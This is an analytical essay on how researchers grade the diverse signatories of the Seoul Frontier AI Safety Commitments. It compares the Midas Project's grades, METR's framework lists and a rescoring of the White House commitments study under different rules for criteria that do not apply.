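# Grading unlike companies on the Seoul AI safety commitments

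## What the Seoul commitments ask, and who signed them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are a voluntary pledge by AI companies to manage the severe risks of their most advanced models. The United Kingdom and South Korea announced the pledge on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, which they co-hosted. Sixteen companies signed it then, and four more joined in February 2025. The central promise is to publish a safety framework, a policy explaining how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models.

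No authority enforces the pledge. Researchers and campaigners have tried to make up for this with scorecards that apply one rubric (a fixed set of criteria and scoring rules) to every company. But the companies have little in common. OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable models in the world, Samsung makes phones, and 01.AI, a Chinese company, has stopped building its own large models. Many criteria that suit OpenAI don't obviously apply to Samsung, so a grader has to decide how to handle those criteria. The fair choice depends in part on what the companies promised.

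### The text of the pledge

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived in AGORA, a public collection of AI laws and policies, has eight numbered commitments under three outcomes. Five belong to the first outcome, that companies manage risk effectively. Commitment I is to assess a model's risks across its whole life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Commitment II is to set thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that the company would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to monitor how close a model comes to them. The company may choose what to measure, such as a model's capabilities or an estimate of the risk itself, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

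Commitment III covers the safeguards that keep risk below the thresholds, such as changing how a model behaves or securing its unreleased weights (its trained parameters). Under Commitment IV, if a model reaches a threshold, the company continues developing and deploying it only if the company judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme case, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Commitment V is to keep investing in the ability to carry out the earlier commitments.

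The second outcome, accountability, has one commitment, VI, which is to assign the roles, responsibilities and resources that the first five require. The third outcome is transparency. Under VII, companies inform the public about how they carry out the earlier commitments, except where this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the details with trusted actors such as their home governments. Under VIII, a company explains how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in its risk assessments, so a company that involves none of them can apparently comply by saying so.

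The commitments leave much to the grader's judgment, because no paragraph fixes where a threshold should lie or how strong a safeguard has to be. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early reaction on the Effective Altruism Forum, went through the eight commitments to see which companies already complied, but set V and VI aside as "too meta to evaluate".

Apart from the numbered commitments, the signatories affirm that they will follow a list of current best practices:

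- red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company try to make a model misbehave
- work towards sharing information
- protection of unreleased weights against hackers and insiders
- incentives for outsiders who find and report flaws
- ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images
- public reports on what models can and cannot do
- research on risks to society
- AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges

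These eight items match, in the same order, the eight voluntary commitments the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a rubric based on those earlier commitments, so its method applies to this part of the Seoul text almost item by item. The item on audio and images is hard to grade across unlike companies, because a company whose models produce only text has nothing to label.

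The companies promise in the opening paragraph to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, in line with the numbered commitments, and to show how they have done so "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks". They gave themselves until the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to publish it.

### Two readings of the promise

The signatories define frontier AI in a footnote as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". They add that every reference to a model in the commitments concerns "frontier AI models or systems only". The definition includes no date or number, so the threshold rises whenever someone releases a better model.

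On one reading, the commitments require nothing of a company until it builds a frontier model. The footnote is the main support for this reading. The opening undertaking also concerns "their frontier AI models and systems", and the framework is meant to demonstrate how the company has developed those models responsibly, so on this reading a company without any has nothing to demonstrate.

On the other reading, every signatory promised to publish a framework, whatever it builds. The promise applies to "the above organisations" and has no condition attached. It also has a deadline, which is hard to reconcile with a duty that begins only when a company reaches the frontier, since that might happen in 2030 or never. The organisers also described the promise without making it depend on reaching the frontier. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America,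 Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), says the companies "will each publish safety frameworks" unless they have already done so, although the same sentence refers to the risks of "their frontier AI models". Computer Weekly's news report *AI Seoul Summit* also says that all sixteen companies said they would publish before the summit in France.

The second reading seems better on whether a company had to publish a framework, because the footnote limits which models the commitments cover, not which companies made the promise. Much of a framework sets out what a company will do if a model reaches a threshold, and the company can write that down years ahead. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has drafted a template for developers who have not reached the frontier, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. So a signatory with modest models could have kept its promise with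 a short document explaining how it would notice that it was nearing the frontier and what it would do then. The first reading is still persuasive on what the framework had to contain, because it would be odd to mark a company down for failing to test a frontier model that it doesn't have.

Researchers who count broken commitments have tended to take the second reading, usually without arguing for it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories, including 01.AI, as having failed to honour their commitment to publish, and makes no allowance for what each company builds. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) avoids the question because it grades only the twelve companies that had published frameworks.

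The White House faced a similar problem with its own pledge. As Wang and colleagues recount, the July 2023 version covered models more powerful than the current industry frontier. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the yardstick to the most advanced model that the company itself had produced, which any company that builds models has. The Seoul signatories, a more varied group, went back to an industry-wide yardstick.

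### The twenty signatories

The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The UK government's web page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition to the list on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported that day that the new signatories were Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. They joined three days before the Paris summit opened and the promise fell due. Their addition raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. A month earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had remarked on how few Chinese companies had signed.

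The table sorts the twenty companies by main business and marks those that have released an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company is marked if it has released any general-purpose model this way, even if its best models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through a service. OpenAI, for example, published open-weight models in August 2025 but keeps its leading models closed.

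| Main business | Have released open weights | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories | Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Magic |
| Cloud and chip companies | Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia | |
| Device maker | | Samsung Electronics |
| National or regional model builders | G42, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Naver, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | |
| Enterprise suppliers | Cohere, IBM | |
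| Changed business since their founding | 01.AI | Inflection AI |

Some companies are hard to place in a single row. Google also sells cloud computing and designs chips. Magic, a small Californian company that aims to automate AI research, is in the top row mostly because of its ambitions. In September 2026 it was training trillion-parameter models but had not yet released them.

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) also gives a rough idea of how far apart the signatories now are. Magic tested models from seven other signatories on 400 private problems in competition mathematics. The pass rates were 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 98% for Anthropic's Claude 5.1, 88% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 83% for Google's Gemini 3.8, 71% for xAI's Grok 4.6, 45% for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and 27% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3. Magic's own model scored 72%. This is one company's test of one subject, so it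 can't settle who is at the frontier, but it does show that the footnote is awkward to apply. If "match or exceed" means what it seems to mean, then on this test OpenAI has a frontier model, Anthropic nearly does, and Google does not, which is very unlikely to be what the signatories intended.

It would be a mistake for a grader to excuse Nvidia as a mere chip maker. MLex did describe it in February 2025 as principally a hardware developer, and its chips matter far more to the industry than its models do. But Magic found that the base version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (the model before any fine-tuning) predicted unseen text better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model. Samsung is a more plausible candidate for special treatment, because its published safety framework concerns AI that runs on devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of such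 documents.

The national and regional builders work in France (Mistral), South Korea (Naver), the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute) and China (Zhipu and MiniMax). Some had made openness part of their identity before they signed. The Technology Innovation Institute's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said in the Seoul announcement that the institute was "committed to open source its large language models". Mistral may not stay in this row for long. *AI to ROI News & Analysis* reported in September 2026 that the company had raised $3.5 billion and was shifting its strategy towards data centres (Rike and Buchanan, 2026).

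Cohere and IBM sell AI mainly to other businesses, and Cohere's view of the risks differed from the start. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, welcomed the attention to misinformation, data security, bias and human oversight in the government's press release, and wanted to prioritize the risks "most likely to create problems". The Seoul text is about severe risks, so a company can hold Gomez's view in good faith and still score badly on a rubric about catastrophes.

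Inflection AI and 01.AI are the hardest to classify. Inflection began as a well-funded developer of its own large models. In 2024 Microsoft licensed those models and hired much of the staff, including two co-founders, and Inflection turned to practical products for businesses, as Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) describes. By July 2026 it had also launched a new consumer product, and Inflection AI (2026) described its assistant, Pi, as running on "custom fine-tuned models".

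Inflection changed course around the time it signed, but 01.AI had begun to do so before signing. KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot* reports that in mid-December 2024 Lee, the company's founder, told the staff who trained its largest models that they would be reassigned. 01.AI joined the Seoul list less than two months later. The Next Web has since reported that it no longer builds foundation models (large general-purpose models) and instead fine-tunes open-weight models from other Chinese developers. Its signature committed it to nothing for the foreseeable future under the first reading of the promise, but required it to publish a framework within three days under the second.

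### When a criterion does not apply

When a criterion doesn't apply to a company, graders can score the criterion as zero, give full credit (a default pass), or drop it from the company's total (exclusion).

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, and two of them concern labels on AI-generated sound and images. Company A makes only text models and meets four of the eight criteria that apply to it. Company B also makes image models, so all ten apply, and it meets five.

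| Rule | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 of 10 = 40% | 5 of 10 = 50% |
| Default pass | 6 of 10 = 60% | 5 of 10 = 50% |
| Exclusion | 4 of 8 = 50% | 5 of 10 = 50% |

Company A is behind B, ahead of B or level with B, and the only thing that has changed is the grader's rule.

Giving a zero for a criterion that doesn't apply is the harshest option, since it punishes a company for not making a product. It makes more sense for things any company could do, and on the second reading of the Seoul promise, publishing a framework is one of them. A default pass has some logic, since a company that makes no images releases no unlabelled ones. Wang and colleagues scored text-only companies this way. But the free points help weak companies most. If Company A met none of the eight applicable criteria, a default pass would give it 20%, while exclusion would give it 0%. If it met seven,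 the scores would be 90% and 87.5%.

Exclusion measures how much a company does of what it could be doing. But it makes each remaining criterion count for more (12.5 points instead of 10 for Company A), and two companies with the same percentage may have been graded on rather different criteria. Benchmarks outside AI safety face the same choice. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *DIB 2020 Scoring guidelines* (2020), for a ranking of technology companies on digital inclusion, allow exceptions on some indicators when a company makes only hardware or runs data centres without consumer products.

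The choice of rule matters most for a signatory with no frontier model, if the grader accepts the first reading of the promise, because none of the eight numbered commitments then applies. The company scores 0% under the zero rule and 100% under the default pass. Exclusion leaves nothing to score, so the grader has to leave the company off the list or put it in a separate category.

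## All signatories on one list: the Midas Project's grades and METR's categories

Two organisations have listed the signatories together, regardless of each company's business. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and campaigns for them to behave better, gave letter grades to the original sixteen. METR sorts all twenty by what they have published, without grading them. This difference matters most for companies like Samsung and IBM, which responded to the Seoul commitments with something other than a frontier lab's safety framework.

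### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker is a website with a report card for each company. It appeared in February 2025, when the companies' promised frameworks were due. In a press release on 19 February, the Midas Project said the companies had promised to implement "red line" policies, which set out in advance how much risk a company would refuse to accept. On its home page, the Midas Project says the tracker covers "the five key components", but doesn't list them there. They may be the five commitments on managing risk.

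The tracker uses American school grades. Anthropic got the highest, a B-, and six companies failed with an F. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component. The Midas Project found all the companies' risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, but it credited many of the policies with addressing serious dangers, such as models that help with biological weapons or deceive their developers about their aims.

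The ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, breaks the tracker's totals down further into six companies that met the commitments in full, four that met them in part and six that fell short. The total is sixteen, so the Midas Project seems to have excused no company, although its press release leaves a little doubt by referring to the companies "that were graded". Neither the report nor the press release mentions a category for companies whose business the commitments didn't fit.

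Six companies met the commitments in full, yet none of them got higher than a B-, probably because the letter grades measure how good a policy is as well as whether the company kept its promise. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director, asked readers not to take the grades too seriously, calling them "one opinionated take" on the quality of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. People who quote the results can easily leave this caveat out, as the ITU does when it repeats the totals as findings.

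### Which companies probably failed

The press release gives only Anthropic's grade and the ITU gives none, so neither gives the grades of Samsung, Naver, IBM, G42, Inflection, Mistral or Zhipu. But METR's records make it possible to guess which companies got the six Fs.

METR compared three companies' policies in August 2024. Its March 2025 update, *Common Elements* (2025), covered nine more, for a total of twelve. METR still counted twelve in December, presumably the same ones. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, signed too late for the tracker. That leaves ten of the original sixteen signatories with a policy METR recognised and six without: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

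The Midas Project also gave six Fs, and the two groups of six are probably similar. If they match, Naver and G42 passed, and Meta and xAI are two of the four companies that complied in part. But the equal counts don't prove anything about a particular company. The Midas Project could have given a weak framework an F and given Samsung a D for effort.

If the guess is right, the Midas Project used grades from B- to D to judge a document, and F mostly to record that a company had no document, or none of the kind it had promised. A reader who sees a C next to one company and an F next to another might think the second has a worse safety policy, when it may have no policy, or no model that needs one.

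Still, there is a good argument for grading every signatory the same way. The companies signed voluntarily, and each got some good publicity from a government announcement. Jimmy Pham, a programme manager at the Midas Project, wanted to stop companies from enjoying the reputational benefits of safety promises they don't keep. If graders excuse any signatory that turns out to have no frontier model, a company can get those benefits without keeping its promises. This justifies marking Samsung down for not doing what it said it would do, but it doesn't justify treating the grade as a measure of how dangerous Samsung is.

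Johnston intended to update the tracker as companies released or changed their policies. xAI had published only a draft in February, and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported the Midas Project's finding that the company then missed its own 10 May deadline for the final version. By December, METR listed a finished framework from xAI. The totals in the press release predate these developments and reflect only the first days after the Seoul deadline. They also leave out the four late signatories.

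### METR's list

In December 2025 METR listed twelve companies with published policies. It listed another six that had agreed to the commitments but had "not yet published" a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It noted separately that IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung had published a safety framework for on-device AI.

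METR describes what the two awkward cases, IBM and Samsung, did and lets readers judge, rather than scoring them zero, giving them full credit or dropping them. This works well for two companies out of twenty, but it would be hard to use in a ranking, and anyone who wants a total still has to decide how to count them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight failures, which matches METR's six plus IBM and Samsung, so it apparently treats a company that published an unusual document the same as one that published nothing.

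The two organisations also want different things. The Midas Project publishes scorecards to put pressure on companies, and a letter grade is easy to put in a headline. METR says that indexing a policy doesn't mean endorsing it. It also offers to help companies that are thinking about writing a policy, so it has some reason not to give an F to a company it hopes to work with, such as Samsung.

The weakness of METR's list is that a company's place among the twelve depends only on having published a policy, however good or bad. A separate analysis, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), partly makes up for this by checking the twelve policies for nine elements:

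- capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards
- security for model weights
- safeguards on deployed models
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- tests that bring out a model's full abilities
- a timetable for testing
- internal or external oversight
- a process for updating the policy

METR doesn't add these up by company, but the totals are easy to work out. Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and Nvidia five each, and Cohere four. All twelve have deployment safeguards, oversight and an update process, which any company with an AI product could describe. The elements missing most often concern testing for dangerous abilities and stopping.

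These totals are a poor guide to quality, because METR records only whether a policy contains each element. G42's policy has all nine, but that doesn't make it as good as Anthropic's. Microsoft's also has all nine, but its thresholds are qualitative. xAI's has six, but METR notes that xAI and Magic rely much more than most companies on quantitative benchmarks. The Midas Project's main complaint was that thresholds were vague, and xAI might well do better than Microsoft on that.

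Some policies also include escape clauses that neither a category nor a count of elements captures. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised certain security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable". Google warned in its framework, from the same month, that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

### Where the signatories stood by late 2026

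For each company, the table lists its document and number of METR elements as of December 2025, and the date of the most recent evidence about its framework.

| Signatory | Document | Elements (of 9) | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 9 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 9 | July 2026 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 9 | July 2026 |
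| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 9 | July 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 9 | December 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 9 | December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 8 | December 2025 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 7 | December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 6 | July 2026 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 5 | December 2025 |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | 5 | December 2025 |
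| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | 4 | December 2025 |
| Samsung | On-device AI Safety Framework | not assessed | December 2025 |
| IBM | Summary of existing governance | not assessed | December 2025 |
| Zhipu AI | None | – | July 2026 |
| Mistral AI | None | – | July 2026 |
| MiniMax | None | – | December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | – | December 2025 |
| Inflection AI | None | – | December 2025 |
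| 01.AI | None | – | December 2025 |

Companies marked December 2025 may have published or revised something since. But little changed during 2025. METR's total was the same in December as in March, which suggests that the deadline got most of the willing companies to publish and that the others felt little pressure afterwards.

The larger laboratories have kept rewriting their policies. Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by November 2026, its fifth version of the year, according to METR's *Published company policies*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also updated theirs by July, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety. The index gave Mistral an F and Zhipu a D- for their safety frameworks.

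Some of the updates made the policies worse. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. The previous December, METR had found conditions for halting both development and deployment in all four companies' policies, so some of the nines in the table may now be too high.

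This matters for the Seoul commitments because Commitment IV is a promise to stop in the extreme case. A company that removes its conditions for stopping has gone back on part of the pledge, but METR still lists it among the twelve companies with published policies, while IBM, which may never have had a model dangerous enough to stop, is not on that list.

### Samsung and IBM

Samsung's framework is for on-device AI, which runs on a phone or other product instead of in a data centre. The model has to fit on the device, so it will be far smaller than a frontier model. It also has its own safety problems. For example, if it works offline, the manufacturer can't watch for misuse as a company running a chatbot can. So it was reasonable for Samsung to write about devices, and a copy of Anthropic's policy would have been of little use to Samsung's customers.

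The document was also clearly written in response to the pledge. In March 2025, METR described Samsung's and IBM's documents as "similar" to the twelve policies and said they were published in response to the Seoul commitments, but it left both out of its comparison of elements.

A grader could find that Samsung broke the promise, kept it in a form suited to its business, or falls outside it. The second verdict fits best, though not perfectly. The signatories promised a framework focused on severe risks, and one that covers only devices wouldn't obviously apply if Samsung trained a large model and ran it on its own servers. Samsung could close that gap with a sentence or two promising to extend the framework before it built such a model. A grader would tell readers more by giving partial credit than by giving an F.

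However, a grader would want to see some procedures in the on-device framework before giving it much credit. Ranking Digital Rights' *Digital platforms*, part of a project that grades technology companies on human rights, found that Samsung had updated its AI ethics principles but had shown no operational policies to guide how it develops and uses algorithms. Human rights are a different subject from catastrophic risk, but the finding suggests that a document with a suitable title may not change what engineers do.

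IBM's case is weaker. By METR's description, its document summarises governance practices the company already had and isn't a framework for severe risks, which were the point of the promise. IBM could argue, perhaps rightly, that its models are nowhere near dangerous enough for such a framework to matter. But it could have said so in a short framework, along the lines of METR's template for companies behind the frontier. IBM therefore broke the promise if it applied to every signatory, though the company probably falls outside it if it applied only to those with frontier models. It's hard to see the summary as a version of the promise adapted to IBM's business, because it leaves out severe risks.

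Still, IBM differs little from some of the twelve companies that have published policies. Cohere also sells AI to businesses, and its policy has only four of METR's nine elements, with no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting anything. The risks it covers include malware, illegal discrimination and insecure code. METR notes that Cohere and Nvidia emphasise risks in particular domains instead of focusing only on catastrophe, but it still counts Cohere as having published a policy. If the Midas Project passed Cohere and failed IBM, the grades may exaggerate the difference between the two companies.

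### Inflection AI and 01.AI

Inflection and 01.AI have published nothing that METR counts as a framework. Both have turned away from building large models of their own, so it is unclear whether they still do the kind of work the commitments were written for. METR's phrase "not yet published" doesn't fit either company very well, because it implies that a framework is coming.

A company that only adapts other people's models doesn't need most of a frontier framework. For instance, it has no large training run to halt, and if it uses an open-weight model, it has no secret original weights to protect. But it still has some responsibility, because fine-tuning can weaken the original developer's safeguards and the company decides who gets the result. A page or two would be enough to explain how it chooses a base model and checks that its changes haven't made the model more dangerous.

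01.AI builds on other Chinese developers' models, and the difficult part for it is choosing a base model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* found in November 2025 that none of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Zhipu and MiniMax) had published a framework, so 01.AI couldn't rely on one from Zhipu or MiniMax even if it built on their models.

01.AI also has less of an excuse than Inflection. It was already giving up large models when it signed, so it must have known it was unlikely to have a frontier model. Inflection signed nine months before the deadline, when its new direction was less settled. Both companies broke the promise if it applied to everyone who signed, but the public learns little about severe risk in 2026 from either failure. A grader could mark such companies as no longer developing large models, give the date they stopped, and record separately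 that they never published.

### Four model builders without a framework

Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute, by contrast, signed as builders of general-purpose models, and there is no obvious reason why a framework wouldn't suit them. Being regional companies with modest resources doesn't excuse them, because G42 and Naver are regional builders too and both published frameworks. G42's has all nine of METR's elements. Zhipu is probably the most important of the four. Its model beat Nvidia's by a wide margin in Magic's mathematics test, and Nvidia has a framework.

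In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), published that July, Zhipu said it had an internal plan to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most things people can) safe and controllable. It said it preferred not to release the plan because its models had not yet reached AGI. By December the company, which now also goes by Z.ai, had indicated that it was developing a plan for existential risk, according to the Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

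The survey asked about AGI, not the Seoul framework, so Zhipu's answer isn't strictly an excuse for breaking the pledge. But the same reasoning would be a poor excuse, because outsiders can't check a plan a company keeps private until its models become dangerous. An F on the publication promise seems fair for Zhipu but not for Samsung.

### How the awkward cases change the total

The overall compliance rate depends a good deal on how a grader treats Samsung, IBM, Inflection and 01.AI. The table uses METR's December 2025 list and counts only whether a company published, not the quality of what it published.

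| Treatment | Published | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count all twenty; credit only METR's twelve | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Credit Samsung as well | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Credit Samsung and IBM | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Credit Samsung; leave out Inflection and 01.AI | 13 of 18 | 72% |
| Leave out Samsung, IBM, Inflection and 01.AI | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| Credit Samsung and IBM; leave out Inflection and 01.AI | 14 of 18 | 78% |

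The fourth row seems the fairest measure of whether companies that still build their own models did roughly what they promised. The second row is better for the narrower question of whether signatories kept their word, because a company's promise still holds after it changes its business. Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute count as failures in every row.

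## Counting what does not apply as a pass: the White House commitments study

Unlike METR, which could describe Samsung's and IBM's documents in words, Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on thirty yes-or-no criteria. When a criterion made little sense for a company, they still had to enter a one or a zero, and they usually entered a one. They also published a reason for each of the 480 scores, so anyone can rescore the companies under another rule.

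The study scores companies on the White House's 2023 pledge, not the Seoul commitments, so a low score doesn't show that a company broke a Seoul promise. Seven companies signed the pledge in July 2023, eight in September and Apple in July 2024. Ten of the sixteen also signed at Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI did not. The study has no scores for the other ten Seoul signatories, including Samsung, Mistral and Zhipu.

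The sixteen companies are about as mixed as the twenty in the Seoul group. Palantir sells data-analysis software, much of it to governments. Scale AI supplies training data and tests other developers' models, while Adobe and Stability AI make image generators.

### How the scorers worked

Wang and colleagues split each of the eight commitments into two to seven criteria, using the pledge's wording. For instance, they split the commitment on securing model weights into three criteria: whether the company has security controls for the weights, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

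A company got a point if its own public documents, gathered by 31 December 2024, showed that it met the criterion. The scorers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They read each company's main documents, then ran a scripted search for every criterion with Perplexity, an AI search engine, to find anything they had missed. A zero means they found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have acted. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything.

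Two of the four authors independently scored all 480 pairs of company and criterion. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The paper describes this as substantial agreement, but two people answering yes-or-no questions by coin toss would agree on about half, so the scorers were only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The paper lists uncertainty about how a commitment applied to a particular company as one of the main causes of disagreement.

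For criteria about a specific model, the scorers judged each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Cohere's Command R+ or IBM's Granite 3.0. They judged Palantir on its software platform AIP and Scale AI on its platform Donovan, because they considered that these companies generally do not build models.

The scorers didn't judge every criterion by a company's flagship model alone. OpenAI's o1 and Microsoft's Phi-4 produce only text, but both companies earned watermarking points for marking images or speech made with other products. It made sense to count OpenAI's image generator. Nvidia, however, got its watermarking points because its flagship models made no audio or images. So when deciding whether the commitment applied, the scorers considered the whole product range of some companies but only the flagship models of others.

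### Full marks for watermarking

The commitment on AI-generated audio and images has four criteria: marking audio, marking images and video, offering a tool that detects the company's own output, and working with others on a technical standard. Anthropic made no audiovisual models, so the scorers gave it all four points by default. Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI also got all four by default. Amazon got one default point, for marking audio, because its Nova models produced images and video but no sound. In total, the scorers gave 33 of the 64 available points for this commitment by default.

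Watermarking was the industry's highest-scoring commitment by far, with an average of 92.2%. Wang and colleagues say that many companies got these points "vacuously", and they report a separate average of 83.9% for companies that do make audio or images. That figure matches 26 points out of 31, which is what remains after dropping the eight companies with nothing to mark and Amazon's audio criterion. In effect, Wang and colleagues excluded criteria that did not apply from this one average and counted them as passes everywhere else. If those criteria had scored zero, the watermarking average would be 26 out of 64, or 41%.

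Only two companies lost points, and both make audiovisual models. Apple scored zero, and Stability AI lost one point, for audio. Under a default pass, a company that doesn't make image generators automatically scores 100%, while one that starts making them can only match that score or do worse. This is tolerable for checking whether anyone broke the promise, but misleading if readers take 92% as a measure of how well the industry labels synthetic media.

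The default pass on the fourth criterion, technical standards, is also doubtful. A text-only company can join a standards group even though it has no images to watermark. The pledge asks for this work only "as appropriate", which gives Anthropic a reasonable defence. Still, a strict grader could have given default passes on three criteria and looked for evidence on the fourth.

### Palantir's perfect score for security

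Palantir got 100% for securing model weights, ahead of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which came next with 67%. Palantir had published nothing that earned the points, but the scorers gave it all three points by default, explaining that it was "not a frontier model developer to our knowledge".

Palantir has no weights to steal, but the stated reason for saying that the weight-security criteria didn't apply to it is too broad. Taken literally, it would also cover Salesforce, whose flagship model, XGen-7B, had only seven billion parameters, and probably IBM. Both got zeros for weight security, and three more points would have raised each company's total by ten percentage points. The scorers presumably meant that Palantir had no significant model of its own, which is a much better reason.

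Even that reason is hard to apply consistently, because the scorers also judged Scale AI on a platform but gave it three zeros for weight security, noting that they had found no relevant evidence. They may have thought that Scale AI had models worth protecting, since they refer elsewhere to other "models built by Scale AI", but if so, they should have said why this mattered. Treating the two companies alike on security would have tied them, since Palantir has 14 points, including its three free points for security, and Scale AI has 11 in the scorers' detailed justifications.

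The Palantir rule would also produce odd results among the Seoul signatories. For example, 01.AI might get full marks for security because it gave up its large models.

### Rescoring the sixteen companies

Palantir's published score is 14 points out of 30, or 47%. It received half of those points, four for watermarking and three for weight security, because those commitments don't apply to what it does. Excluding the seven points from the total would give it 7 out of 23, or 30%, and scoring them as zeros would give it 7 out of 30, or 23%.

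Anthropic has 24 out of 30 points, or 80%, but four of those points are default passes on items that don't apply to it. Excluding those items gives it 20 out of 26, or 76.9%, and scoring them as zeros gives it 20 out of 30, or 66.7%. Google has 23 out of 30, or 76.7%, under every rule, because none of its points are default passes. Anthropic is therefore about three percentage points ahead of Google with default passes, about a quarter of a point ahead with exclusion and ten points behind with zeros.

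The table applies the same arithmetic to all sixteen companies, using the reasons that Wang and colleagues give for each score.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Free points | Default pass | Exclusion | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 0 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | Yes | 4 | 80.0% | 76.9% | 66.7% |
| Google | Yes | 0 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 0 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
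| Meta | Yes | 0 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Amazon | Yes | 1 | 66.7% | 65.5% | 63.3% |
| IBM | Yes | 4 | 53.3% | 46.2% | 40.0% |
| Nvidia | Yes | 4 | 50.0% | 42.3% | 36.7% |
| Salesforce | No | 4 | 50.0% | 42.3% | 36.7% |
| Palantir | No | 7 | 46.7% | 30.4% | 23.3% |
| Cohere | Yes | 4 | 43.3% | 34.6% | 30.0% |
| Adobe | No | 0 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Stability AI | No | 0 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
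| Inflection AI | Yes | 4 | 36.7% | 26.9% | 23.3% |
| Scale AI | No | 4 | 36.7% | 26.9% | 23.3% |
| Apple | No | 0 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

The top of the ranking is fairly stable unless the grader scores inapplicable criteria as zeros. The larger changes are lower down. Palantir is ten points ahead of Adobe and Stability AI when inapplicable criteria count as passes, but about six points behind them when those criteria are excluded. Cohere also drops below both with exclusion. Adobe and Stability AI make images, so they did not get automatic passes on watermarking, and counting inapplicable criteria as passes put them behind companies that met a smaller share of the criteria that applied to them.

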